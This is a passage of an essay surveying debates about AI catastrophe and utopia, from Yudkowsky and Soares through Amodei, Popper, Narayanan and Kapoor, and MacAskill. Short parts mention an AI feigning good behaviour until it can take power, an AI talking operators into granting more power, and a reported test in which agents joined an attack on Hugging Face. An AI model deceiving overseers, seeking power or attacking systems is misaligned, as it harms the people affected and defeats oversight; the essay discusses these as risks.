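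Soares and a friend disagree about what to learn from SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have roughly required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped write the bill, concluded that it was slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it was too timid, because someone who believed everybody was about to die would be unlikely to ask only for annual reports, and politicians had treated the bill as ordinary regulation of a young industry. He admits that each of them found support for what he already believed.

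His better evidence is the response to the book before it came out. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised it strongly, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. So blunt talk didn't make serious people dismiss the authors, but praise for the book doesn't show that such warnings make people act or lead to laws.

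Soares also opposes arguing that even a small chance of extinction deserves attention because the stakes are so high. One reader of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* pointed out that people hear such arguments all the time and have learned to ignore them. Soares agreed, and added that he doesn't think the chance is small. He asks others to state the danger as they see it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would be dishonest if she repeated the title of his book, but she could still say that companies are taking an outrageous risk.

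Jonas was less confident that honesty would be enough. He wondered whether averting an ecological disaster might take a benign tyranny, or even Plato's "noble lie", a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good. Dinneen (2014) defends him in *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’*, arguing that he meant these remarks themselves to frighten people into changing willingly, before somebody forced them to. Even so, a public that suspects a noble lie has good reason to ignore the next warning, which is roughly Soares's worry.

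### A disaster with no second attempt

People usually learn to handle a dangerous technology through accidents. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable causes, including damaged wiring and a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven missions that later tried to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky thinks humanity could solve the problem of superintelligence if it had unlimited time and retries. But in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he says "We do not get to learn from our mistakes and try again", because the first serious mistake would kill everyone.

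In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky uses stories about engineers and generals to answer the usual reply that developers get plenty of practice on weaker systems. NASA had experience with earlier probes and knew the relevant physics when it launched the Mars Observer in 1992, but it lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. Fuel vapours had probably leaked during 11 months in zero gravity, conditions that no test on Earth had quite reproduced. Similarly, testing an AI that is too weak to take over doesn't show developers how it would behave if it could.

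Having a way to fix mistakes doesn't always help, because it can break too. In 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update for its battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. They then couldn't send any more updates, including one to fix the antenna.

These cases show that projects with one attempt are hard, but not how likely this one is to fail. Viking 1 had already worked for six years when it failed. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, also asks whether there has to be a critical attempt. He ties the idea to the first moment when AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. That moment never comes if people keep AI systems from gaining that power. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree, since this is roughly what they want governments to ensure.

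Waiting to learn from a smaller AI disaster may not work. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that Covid didn't lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although a laboratory accident was at least a possible cause. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists conditions a disaster would have to meet to prompt a useful response. For example, it has to be sudden and surprising, and people have to blame AI for it and turn against further development. A pandemic that someone created with an AI's help could easily fail the last two conditions, because investigators might never discover the AI's part in it, and governments might want better AI to develop vaccines.

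### Does precaution forbid everything?

The main philosophical objection is that a rule of avoiding any possible catastrophe forbids every option, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued for years. Building superintelligence might kill everyone, but without it, everyone might die in a pandemic that only superintelligence could have stopped, so the rule forbids both choices. Even Dupuy accepts something like this. He stressed the limits of the precautionary principle and, according to Delannoy's review of his 2002 book, came close to calling it self-contradictory.

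The best reply is that a catastrophe has to be plausible, not merely imaginable, before it gets priority. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, for instance, would apply precaution only to realistic outcomes. People who warn of a disaster should explain how it would come about and give evidence that the steps could happen. This standard rules out many of the rival catastrophes. For example, humanity has survived every pandemic so far without a superintelligence, so a pandemic that only a superintelligence could stop is fairly far-fetched.

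If dangers remain on both sides, it matters which mistake people could undo. Governments that stop the development of superintelligence can allow it again in ten years, but nobody can reverse extinction. Some of the people who die during those ten years might have lived with better medicine, and their deaths are irreversible too, but the survivors could still decide to resume development.

This argument supports a pause much better than a permanent ban, which could itself count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. It also assumes the pause would be temporary. If enforcing it required the kind of tyranny Jonas considered, the tyrants might not step down afterwards.

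Someone also has to set the threshold, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about which side of it extinction falls on. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think their case depends on such a threshold. In "Are you saying we need provably safe AI?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that society should take justified risks and do not ask for proof of safety. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, not to one with faulty seatbelts. Braking before a cliff requires no special rule of precaution, but the passengers do have to agree that the cliff is there. Whether AI poses such a danger depends, as Kraus wrote in *Lawfare* in December 2025, on how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong ones could actually defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

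## The case for picturing a good future

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe think that warnings are not enough, and that people also need to know what kind of future they are trying to reach. Two European writers had already developed this idea at length around the time of the Second World War.

### Polak and Bloch on hope

Fred Polak, a Dutch sociologist and government adviser, published his main work in 1955, and Elise Boulding translated it in 1961 as *The Image of the Future*. According to his entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, he tried to show that positive images of the future preceded, accompanied, and helped bring about every great social transformation in the West, from classical Greece to parliamentary democracy.

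In *Why Imagine The Future?*, Boulding argues that people constantly imagine things that don't exist yet, and that these images shape their intentions, which in turn shape the daily choices of families, businesses and nations. If most people in a country pictured AI curing disease, for example, more students might choose biology and more politicians might vote to fund clinical trials. Polak, writing for a Europe paralysed by the Second World War, thought that a culture doesn't survive for long once its image of the future decays.

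"Preceded and accompanied" covers two possibilities. If the images came first, they may have caused the changes, but if they came at the same time, people in a rising society may simply have had good reason to picture a better future. To tell these apart, Polak would have needed to look just as hard for societies that had splendid images but did not rise. A compelling image can also lead a society to disaster. The Soviet Union invested and organised around one, and millions of people starved.

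Polak also distinguished optimism about the world from optimism about people's power to change it. A reader who likes the ending of *AI 2040* but sees no part in it for herself has only the first kind.

The German philosopher Ernst Bloch wrote *The Principle of Hope* (*Das Prinzip Hoffnung*) mostly between 1938 and 1947. In it, he called fear passive and wrote that hope makes people throw themselves into changing things. Jonas, whose German title, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, is an answer to Bloch's, wanted people to consult their fears first.

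Bloch wrote that everyone daydreams about a better life, but that some daydreams are stale escapism that swindlers can exploit, while others stop people from putting up with what is bad. He thought people could train the better kind by learning how the world is changing and what it could become. He called the result *docta spes*, or comprehended hope, and considered fraudulent hope one of the worst enemies of the human race.

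He borrowed a test from a passage by the Russian critic Pisarev that Lenin had quoted. Pisarev distinguished dreams that run ahead of events from dreams that go off in a direction events can never take. He thought the gap between dream and reality does no harm as long as the dreamer believes in the dream, watches life attentively, compares the two, and works conscientiously to make the dream real. By this test, a patient who reads that AI will cure her illness and waits for it is only wishing. A doctor who reads the same thing, works out that a shortage of trial volunteers will delay new drugs, and starts recruiting some would pass.

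People can be wrongly confident that their own dream passes the test. Bloch thought only Marxism could bring about the happiness people had always dreamed of. He was briefly East Germany's leading philosopher, but its Marxist ideologists soon considered him a deviator, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ernst Bloch*.

### Amodei's hopeful essay and his warning

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei does more of Pisarev's checking than most people who write hopefully about AI. He begins by explaining why he had mostly avoided the subject. Market forces will probably deliver many of AI's benefits anyway, whereas the risks depend on what people do, so he can achieve more by talking about risks. The head of an AI company who praises AI also sounds like a propagandist, and he dislikes it when such people talk like prophets leading their followers to salvation. Discussions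 of radical futures also tend to include uploaded minds and space exploration, which make most readers take the subject less seriously.

He wrote the essay anyway because he thinks fear alone doesn't motivate people enough. In his view, they also need an outcome that leaves everyone better off, "something to rally people to rise above their squabbles".

Amodei's remark about market forces is a strong argument against essays like his, since companies will look for cancer drugs whether or not anyone describes a world without cancer. It applies less to his hopes for democracy, because he sees no reason to think AI inherently favours democracy and says people will have to fight for it. Describing a good outcome could make more difference there. But he is much less confident about his political ideas than his medical ones, and admits they may be "unrealistically utopian".

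To keep his predictions sober, Amodei asks what would still limit an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Cells grow at their own pace, clinical trials take years, people are slow to change their laws and habits, and some physical processes cannot be reversed. He therefore rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world within days, but he also rejects the idea that it would add very little. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks that many more talented researchers could increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold.

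By the end, he describes "a thing of transcendent beauty" and expects the sight of it to move many people to tears, which is close to the religious tone he set out to avoid.

His plan for getting there is a bigger problem for an essay meant to rally everyone, because a reader in Beijing might reasonably not find it inspiring. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries, and to use it to gain military superiority. The coalition would then share the benefits with countries that support its strategy, until its adversaries gave up competing.

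In January 2026, Amodei published a 20,000-word companion essay on the dangers, "The Adolescence of Technology" (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). *On The Adolescence of Technology*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes it at length. Amodei asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears in about 2027. The country might be hostile. Terrorists might use its citizens as mercenaries, or a dictator or a company might use them to seize power. Even a peaceful country might put huge numbers of people out of work or change the world too fast. Amodei had written the best-known hopeful essay about AI, but he turned to a warning when he wanted to "jolt people awake" and get politicians to pay attention.

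A passage in Amodei's new essay counts against the old one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him calling AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very difficult to restrain it at all. If he is right, describing AI's benefits well may make it harder to restrain.

Amodei avoids religious and science-fiction language in both essays, and in the second he criticises people who warn of doom for using it. Mowshowitz says this criticism dismisses them without answering their arguments, and points out that any future with very powerful AI will sound like science fiction. His reply also applies to hopeful futures. The idea of uploaded minds may well put readers off, but that doesn't affect whether a good future would contain them.

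### What "existential hope" means

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) offers a more exact way to describe how much there is to gain. It defines an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. The opposite is an existential eucatastrophe, an event that "causes there to be much more expected value after the event than before". "Eucatastrophe" is J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe.

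Their main example is a totalitarian regime that takes over the whole earth. Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100, every other future is worth nothing, and humanity has a 60% chance of flourishing, so the expected value is 60. The regime then takes over and leaves people a 5% chance of escape, after which their prospects would be as good as before. The expected value falls by 95% to 3 (5% of 60), so the takeover is an existential catastrophe. If people do escape, the expected value rises twentyfold, back to 60, so the escape is an existential eucatastrophe.

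Bostrom's older definition, which most people still use, requires the loss to be permanent. If people later escaped the takeover, it would be odd to call it an existential catastrophe in that sense, although people should clearly try just as hard to prevent it.

Under the new definition, pessimists have the most room for existential hope. Someone who thinks humanity already has a 90% chance of flourishing can't expect any event to raise the expected value of the future by more than about a ninth, unless it opens up a better future than she had counted on. Someone who puts the chance at 5% could see a treaty that raised it to 50% as a tenfold gain, though she may think such a treaty is unlikely.

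Existential hope in this sense is a probability, so it doesn't depend on anyone feeling hopeful or picturing anything. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say people can increase it by preparing the world well for whatever obstacles come, which doesn't require any idea of what utopia looks like. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes eucatastrophes as events that are as good as existential catastrophes are bad, but treats the concept's practical usefulness as a separate question.

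### Recruits, rivals and voters

People who want more hopeful stories about AI expect several practical benefits from them. Talented people would rather build something extraordinary than only prevent a disaster, so more of them would work on making AI go well. A shared dream would give rival countries common ground that a threat cannot. And voters who saw what they stood to gain would support sensible safety rules and public investment.

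The claim about recruitment is plausible, but a graduate inspired by the idea of a world without disease might join a company racing to build AI rather than a team trying to make it safe. The claim about rivals is too strong. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer because of a threat, and they didn't need a vision of a better future to do it. Such a vision can also divide people if they think whoever achieves it first will keep most of the benefits.

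In a Pew Research Center survey from spring 2025, 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. Advocates of the hopeful message cite the survey as evidence that voters haven't heard it, but most people already had at least as much excitement as concern. The survey also doesn't show whether more excitement would make people support safety rules or grow impatient with them.

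Research on loss aversion seems to support the use of warnings. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that losing a sum of money hurts more than winning the same sum pleases. For example, many people turn down a coin toss in which they would win $150 or lose $100. Advocates of hopeful stories reply that these experiments concerned small personal gambles with known odds, and that nobody knows the odds of extinction. The objection is fair, but these advocates rely on research about health messages, which also concerns personal decisions with fairly well-known consequences.

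In a meta-analysis of 94 studies, Gallagher and Updegraff (2012) found that messages about the benefits of a healthy habit were slightly better than messages about the disadvantages of not having it at getting people to act to prevent illness, such as by giving up smoking. They found no such advantage for attitudes or intentions.

The two kinds of message also differ much less than a utopia and a dystopia do. "If you stop smoking, you will probably live longer" and "if you keep smoking, you will probably die sooner" give a smoker nearly the same information and the same advice. A story about a world without disease usually describes what everyone will receive, whatever the reader does. The health research therefore supports hopeful messages about AI only weakly, and mainly those that ask people to do something specific. Psychologists have also tested how imagining a better society affects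 people, and those experiments are better evidence.

Loss aversion might even strengthen the case for picturing a good future, because it applies to things people already think of as theirs. Someone who regards a world without cancer as her grandchildren's inheritance may mind extinction more than someone who never pictured such a world. This is a guess, but if it is right, people who warn of catastrophe have a reason to describe good futures too.

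### Why utopias put people off

The case for picturing a good future assumes that somebody can describe one that people like. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, says he collected utopias from existing books, added some of his own, and asked several hundred people to rate them. None averaged as high as 4 out of 5. He also attended the annual conference of the Society for Utopian Studies, where much of the discussion was about dystopias.

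Karnofsky thinks that detailed utopias sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because people get much of their satisfaction, and many of their jokes, from conflict and difficulty. They sound homogeneous because the author has to describe one way of life, and most readers would prefer a different one. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't list, so any invented world seems to lack something. His example is *Walden Two*, a novel about a community where people work four hours a day and spend the rest on art, chess and tennis. Each detail sounds like an improvement, but he ends up picturing fake smiles and half-hearted tennis.

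Leaving out the details helps only partly. The highest-scoring utopia in his survey had enough wealth for all and let everyone do whatever they wanted as long as they left others alone. This surprised him, because most respondents were on the political left. But a world like that is hard to picture, so it isn't very compelling.

Single improvements scored much higher. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky reports scores of at least 4.5 for a world where no one goes hungry, one without violent conflict, and one without racial or sexual discrimination. Hanson's point about trade-offs may explain this, since people can wish for an end to hunger without deciding what they would give up for it. His point also fits *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei is most definite about disease and vaguest about how people will earn a living. He suspects the answer to the latter is something nobody has yet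 envisioned well.

Karnofsky's remedy is to offer a range of utopias so that readers can find one that suits them. The most conservative is the present world without cancer. In the most radical, everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time, which many people would call a dystopia. In one of the worlds in between, nobody lacks food or medicine, and people compete to make art, games and discoveries. A "song" there might consist of 50 simulated years of someone's life, including a marriage that slowly fails, and end when the person walks into a bar and hears a band play exactly the right tune. This world still has jealousy, cliques and disappointing careers. In his last version, people choose one of these worlds by walking through a door, and can arrange to come back and choose again.

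Bostrom has spent more effort on the problem of dullness. His "Letter from Utopia" (2008) is written as a letter from a possible future person, who asks a human alive today to imagine a life far beyond the moments of joy they have felt. The writer admits that words can't convey what it is like, and Karnofsky counts the letter among the abstract utopias. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would be left for people to do if machines did everything better. His answer includes pleasure, rich experiences, activities that people enjoy for their own sake, and some purposes that would remain because other people want a human to fulfil them. People could also set themselves goals, as players of a game do. Climbers already walk up mountains that they could reach by helicopter. Amodei similarly says that he enjoys trying to cycle up a mountain faster and doesn't mind that someone somewhere is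 much better at it.

Yudkowsky thinks a good future should seem alien. In "Eutopia is Scary" (2009), he imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin into the present. Some things would delight Franklin, but others would horrify him, including some real improvements. By the same reasoning, a future you find entirely comfortable is probably too close to your own tastes. Yudkowsky suggests looking for a world that would shock even you at first but that you might come to see as better. In a companion essay, "Building Weirdtopia", he recommends practicing by inventing a "weirdtopia" alongside each utopia and dystopia.

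Karnofsky agrees that much of the modern world would horrify someone from 300 years ago, but points out that a person who lived through all 300 years, one step at a time, might feel fine about it. He therefore wants only to convince people that a utopia they would like is possible, even if nobody can describe it yet, and not to have them agree on one and then build it. That possibility may be reason enough to prevent extinction, but anyone who hopes to unite rival governments behind a shared vision will need to describe it in more detail.

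## The case for avoiding both extremes

The philosopher Karl Popper thought governments should never act on a detailed vision of that kind. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he traced totalitarianism to philosophers' grand plans for society, beginning with Plato's. He called this work his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*.

People who want to avoid both extremes don't all share Popper's reasons. He objected to a way of governing, so his argument would matter even if AI became extremely powerful. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will have the kind of power that both extremes require. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) objects to the language, calling both the panic about rogue minds and the utopian hype "broken metaphors" that derail lawmaking. Other critics say that talk of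 doom distracts from present harms or helps companies sell AI.

Some people avoid both extremes simply because they want balance. Carroll, Holmström and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Utopia and Dystopia Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI to displace some jobs and make other workers more capable. They may well be right about jobs, but a view isn't more likely to be true just because it lies between two others.

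### Popper on rebuilding a whole society

Popper contrasted two ways of improving a society. A "utopian engineer" decides what the ideal society looks like and then rebuilds everything to match. A "piecemeal engineer" looks for the most urgent evil, changes one institution to reduce it, and checks whether the change worked. His examples of piecemeal reforms include unemployment insurance and arbitration courts.

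A government that expects AI to bring abundance might try to rebuild its schools, courts, taxes and hospitals around it within five years. Popper would say its officials can't know what their plan will do, because knowledge of how societies work comes from experience, and nobody has experience of changing so much at once. People inside the new institutions will also behave in ways the plan didn't allow for, so the officials will have to improvise, which Popper called "unplanned planning".

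The officials will also learn little from their mistakes. If youth unemployment doubles in the third year, the cause could be the schools, the taxes, AI itself or some combination, because they all changed at once. If the officials had changed only the schools, they would have a fair idea where to look.

Rebuilding a society inconveniences many people for years, so the officials have to ignore most complaints if they want to finish. Popper thought they would end up suppressing reasonable criticism as well as unreasonable, and would say, like Lenin, that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A teacher who reports that the AI tutors don't work then seems to be standing in the way of abundance, even though the officials badly need her report.

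In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 address, Popper added that no scientific method can settle which ideal society is best. Utopians who disagree therefore can't resolve the matter by evidence, and must win over or crush one another. They also need everyone to keep wanting the same thing for decades. If their successors prefer a different ideal, the sacrifices may have been for nothing.

Popper argued that every new tax or type of insurance is already an experiment under real conditions. This was his answer to utopians who might object that small experiments teach us little about big changes. Engineers can design whole factories on paper only because they learned from many small mistakes in earlier ones. Few manufacturers would put a new engine into production without building a model first.

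The Soviet Union's collectivisation of farming is a good example of what Popper feared. Food production fell sharply and some 10 million people died. Yet according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when he wrote the book he regarded the Soviet experiments, or at least the early ones, as piecemeal. He didn't yet know how bad they had been, but his view of them suggests that his distinction is much easier to apply after a disaster than while a policy is being carried out.

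### An infinite good and an infinite bad

In "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988), the British philosopher Isaiah Berlin explained why well-meaning people might accept so much suffering. If they believe humanity can be made just, happy and creative for ever, he wrote, any sacrifice seems justified. An executive who expects superintelligence to end disease for good could use the same reasoning against safety tests, since each month of testing would delay the cure for everyone who comes later.

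Berlin replied that the sacrifices are certain and the ideal isn't. He also thought a perfect society was impossible in principle, because good things such as liberty and equality conflict, and people have to choose between them. *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (Cornelissen, 2014) quotes a related remark of Berlin's, that people who put their faith in a single "world-transforming phenomenon" come to treat moral and political problems as technical ones. Berlin was thinking of events like the proletarian revolution, but the remark fits some hopes for superintelligence rather well.

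The same reasoning applies to an infinite loss. Suppose an official assigns human extinction a value of minus infinity. Any plan that leaves some chance of extinction then has an expected value of minus infinity, so a plan that leaves a 9% chance looks as bad as one that leaves 1%. If she instead counts only how much a plan reduces the risk, even a one-in-a-billion reduction has infinite value and could justify a war. Jonas refused to weigh humanity's existence against any benefit, though he didn't do this calculation.

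The remedy is to stop treating extinction as an infinite loss while still taking it seriously. The death of 8 billion people is a finite loss, and it is bad enough to justify expensive precautions. An official who treats it as finite can still ask what each precaution costs and how much it helps.

Popper advised fighting concrete evils instead of pursuing abstract goods, because people who suffer from poverty or war can describe them, which makes agreement easier. In 1947 he feared that new weapons would destroy civilisation, perhaps within a decade, and he supported an international police force, so he didn't object to large institutions as such. But his advice supports people who warn of AI catastrophe less than it might seem to, because nobody has experienced extinction by AI, and people disagree about it roughly as much as they disagree about utopias.

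A government that tried to prevent extinction by any means could therefore run into the problems Popper described. It couldn't foresee all the effects of controlling every powerful computer. If no catastrophe came, it couldn't easily tell whether its controls had prevented one. And it might come to see anyone who criticised its inspectors as a danger to humanity.

Popper's emphasis on misery also can't explain by itself what is wrong with extinction. As the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958, a ruler who cared only about reducing suffering would have a reason to kill everyone painlessly.

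### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that utopian and dystopian pictures of AI both treat it as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent, which looks after people in the utopia and replaces them in the dystopia. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

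Narayanan and Kapoor think this premise confuses capability with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But an AI system gets power only if people connect it to things and let it act, and people with AI tools also become more capable. People who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable AI from gaining power, so they try to give it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical that this will work well enough, and would rather limit AI's power.

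"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Others can check both predictions. If the one about persuasion is wrong, limiting an AI's power would be much harder, because the AI could talk its operators into giving it more.

They also expect AI to change the economy over decades. Researchers have to invent a method, companies have to build useful products with it, and then people have to change how they work. Factory owners saw little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until they redesigned their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

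Adoption is slower still where mistakes have serious consequences. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which does little to help doctors who haven't yet noticed the sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the same caution protects people from an AI with the wrong aims. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down long before anyone gives it a more important job. An AI might instead behave well until it has enough power to stop pretending, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an engineering problem, which developers can work on with the help of other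 AI systems.

If they are right, governments should concentrate on "resilience", which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong. For instance, they would block fraudulent emails written with AI by improving email filters rather than relying on the AI to refuse, because it can't distinguish a persuasive message meant for fraud from one meant for marketing. They also want developers to report accidents, the law to protect whistleblowers, and governments to hire more technical experts. They call such policies "no regret" because they would help whatever AI turns out to be like.

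They oppose most "nonproliferation", which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread, and that if everyone depended on a few companies' models, a single flaw could affect everyone. They also think compromise between the two approaches is unlikely to work. Licences might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, licensing mainly gives a few companies more power.

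Many opponents of Narayanan and Kapoor begin with a probability of catastrophe, such as Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such numbers because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. But astronomers got their answer years before any possible impact, and nobody can promise that AI researchers will get theirs before a catastrophe could happen.

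They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to licences, but the belief that AI is safe is controversial too, and companies that act on it expose everyone else to the risk.

### How the normal view looks in late 2026

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned readers not to judge their view by the latest model. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities improve quickly, so a laboratory breakthrough wouldn't refute their view. When the *AI 2027* team asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that it would look pretty much like 2025. They declined to offer scenarios for later dates, and wrote that if their view is wrong, it is probably wrong as a whole.

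The fairest tests are therefore paid work and actual harm. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that passing a bar exam is weak evidence of being able to practise law. The Remote Labor Index instead tests AI on real freelance projects. "Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) found that the best system matched a human professional on 2.5% of them. "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3%. The gap between AI's performance on exams and on real jobs has shrunk a good deal in about a year.

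Epoch AI's "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own research, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any of them. A model that can do a job also won't necessarily be given it. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), the historian Lee Vinsel says people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable", and calls it boring.

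Recursive self-improvement, where AI systems develop better AI systems, is harder to reconcile with the normal view. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that researchers were nowhere close to it and that it wouldn't lead to superintelligence anyway. In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% of them, up from 23% in March. This isn't full self-improvement, but it no longer seems right to say that researchers are nowhere close to it.

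Narayanan has become more cautious. In 2025 self-improvement wasn't supposed to matter much to the argument, but in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) he calls the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation that will gather evidence on self-improvement, among other things. They still expect human institutions to set the pace of change.

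A security incident in July 2026 raised a different problem, because Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI hadn't deployed these agents to customers, so slow adoption gave no protection. In defence of the normal view, the obvious remedies are ordinary ones that the two already recommend, such as giving a system access only to what it needs.

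In *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), the blogger theahura thinks the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI can learn to do everything a human can, including managing other AIs. He sees no reason why it couldn't, since companies can pay people to record themselves at work and train the next model on the recordings. This matters for Narayanan and Kapoor because they expect more and more people to supervise AI for a living. If AI becomes better than people at supervising too, people could still insist on doing it themselves, but competition would give them a reason not to.

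### Protopia and viatopia

Someone who rejects both extremes still needs some idea of what to aim for. In *The Technium* (2014), Kevin Kelly calls himself "a protopian, not a utopian". His protopia improves a little each year but never runs out of problems, because he thinks each new technology creates almost as many as it solves. People can use a stone hammer to build a house or kill someone, but they have a choice that nobody had before, which Kelly counts as a small gain. An improvement of 1% a year would double what people have in about 70 years.

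Kelly opposes prohibitions, which he says only postpone a technology. He thinks people learn to steer a technology by using it. A health ministry taking this protopian approach might let doctors use an AI system for diagnosis, publish the system's errors, and tighten the rules each year where the errors were worst. People who fear superintelligence could agree that a prohibition would only postpone it and still want one, since *AI 2040* recommends a delay.

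Compounding also works only if nothing ends it. Suppose life improves by 1% a year but each year also carries a 1% chance of losing everything. The expected value after a year is 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999 times what it was, so the risk cancels the whole gain. A protopian who expects a risk of this size has to give it priority over the small improvements.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar complaint in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). He expects superintelligence to be a change on the scale of the evolution of our species, and to confront people with many huge problems at once. Solving the most urgent one, he argues, won't help them decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser first. He also rejects utopias, because later generations have found most of them appalling.

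MacAskill proposes aiming for a viatopia, "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". Its members don't have to know what that future is, just as a teenager can get a good education without having a career in mind. He suggests things that would be useful whatever people later decide they want, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also wants to keep many futures possible and to help people reflect on their values.

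In his essay, he leaves the details for later, but one fitting policy would be a treaty barring countries and companies from claiming permanent ownership of other planets before, say, 2100. A utopian would want to decide now who should own them, while a protopian would probably wait until a dispute arose.

A viatopia may be less neutral than it sounds, because people can't judge whether a society is "on track" without some idea of where it should be heading. Someone who thinks a good life is simple and traditional may not want ever more wealth and technology. MacAskill also wants viatopian institutions to be hard to overturn, and Popper would have asked how people could correct them if they turned out badly.

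### Utopian aims and small reforms

One person can be both of Popper's kinds of engineer, utopian and piecemeal. In his 1942 plan for a British welfare state, the economist William Beveridge wrote that it was "a time for revolutions, not for patching". Parliament then carried out much of his plan through separate laws on family allowances, national insurance and health care, and later governments amended them. Popper's examples of piecemeal reform include health and unemployment insurance, which in Britain owed a good deal to Beveridge.

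In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper says a piecemeal reformer may have a blueprint of an ideal society in mind, and he doesn't reject an ideal merely because it seems unrealisable. He objects to people who rebuild everything at once to fit the blueprint and stop listening to complaints. A reader of *AI 2040* could therefore support its yearly dividend, ask a government to try a small one first, and change her mind if the trial went badly, without giving up the hope that made her interested.

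### When the first mistake is final

The more serious objection is that Popper's reason for favouring piecemeal reforms may not apply to superintelligence. He favoured them because, if they go wrong, "the damage is not very great" and people can readjust. People could not readjust if Yudkowsky is right that the first serious mistake with superintelligence would kill everyone.

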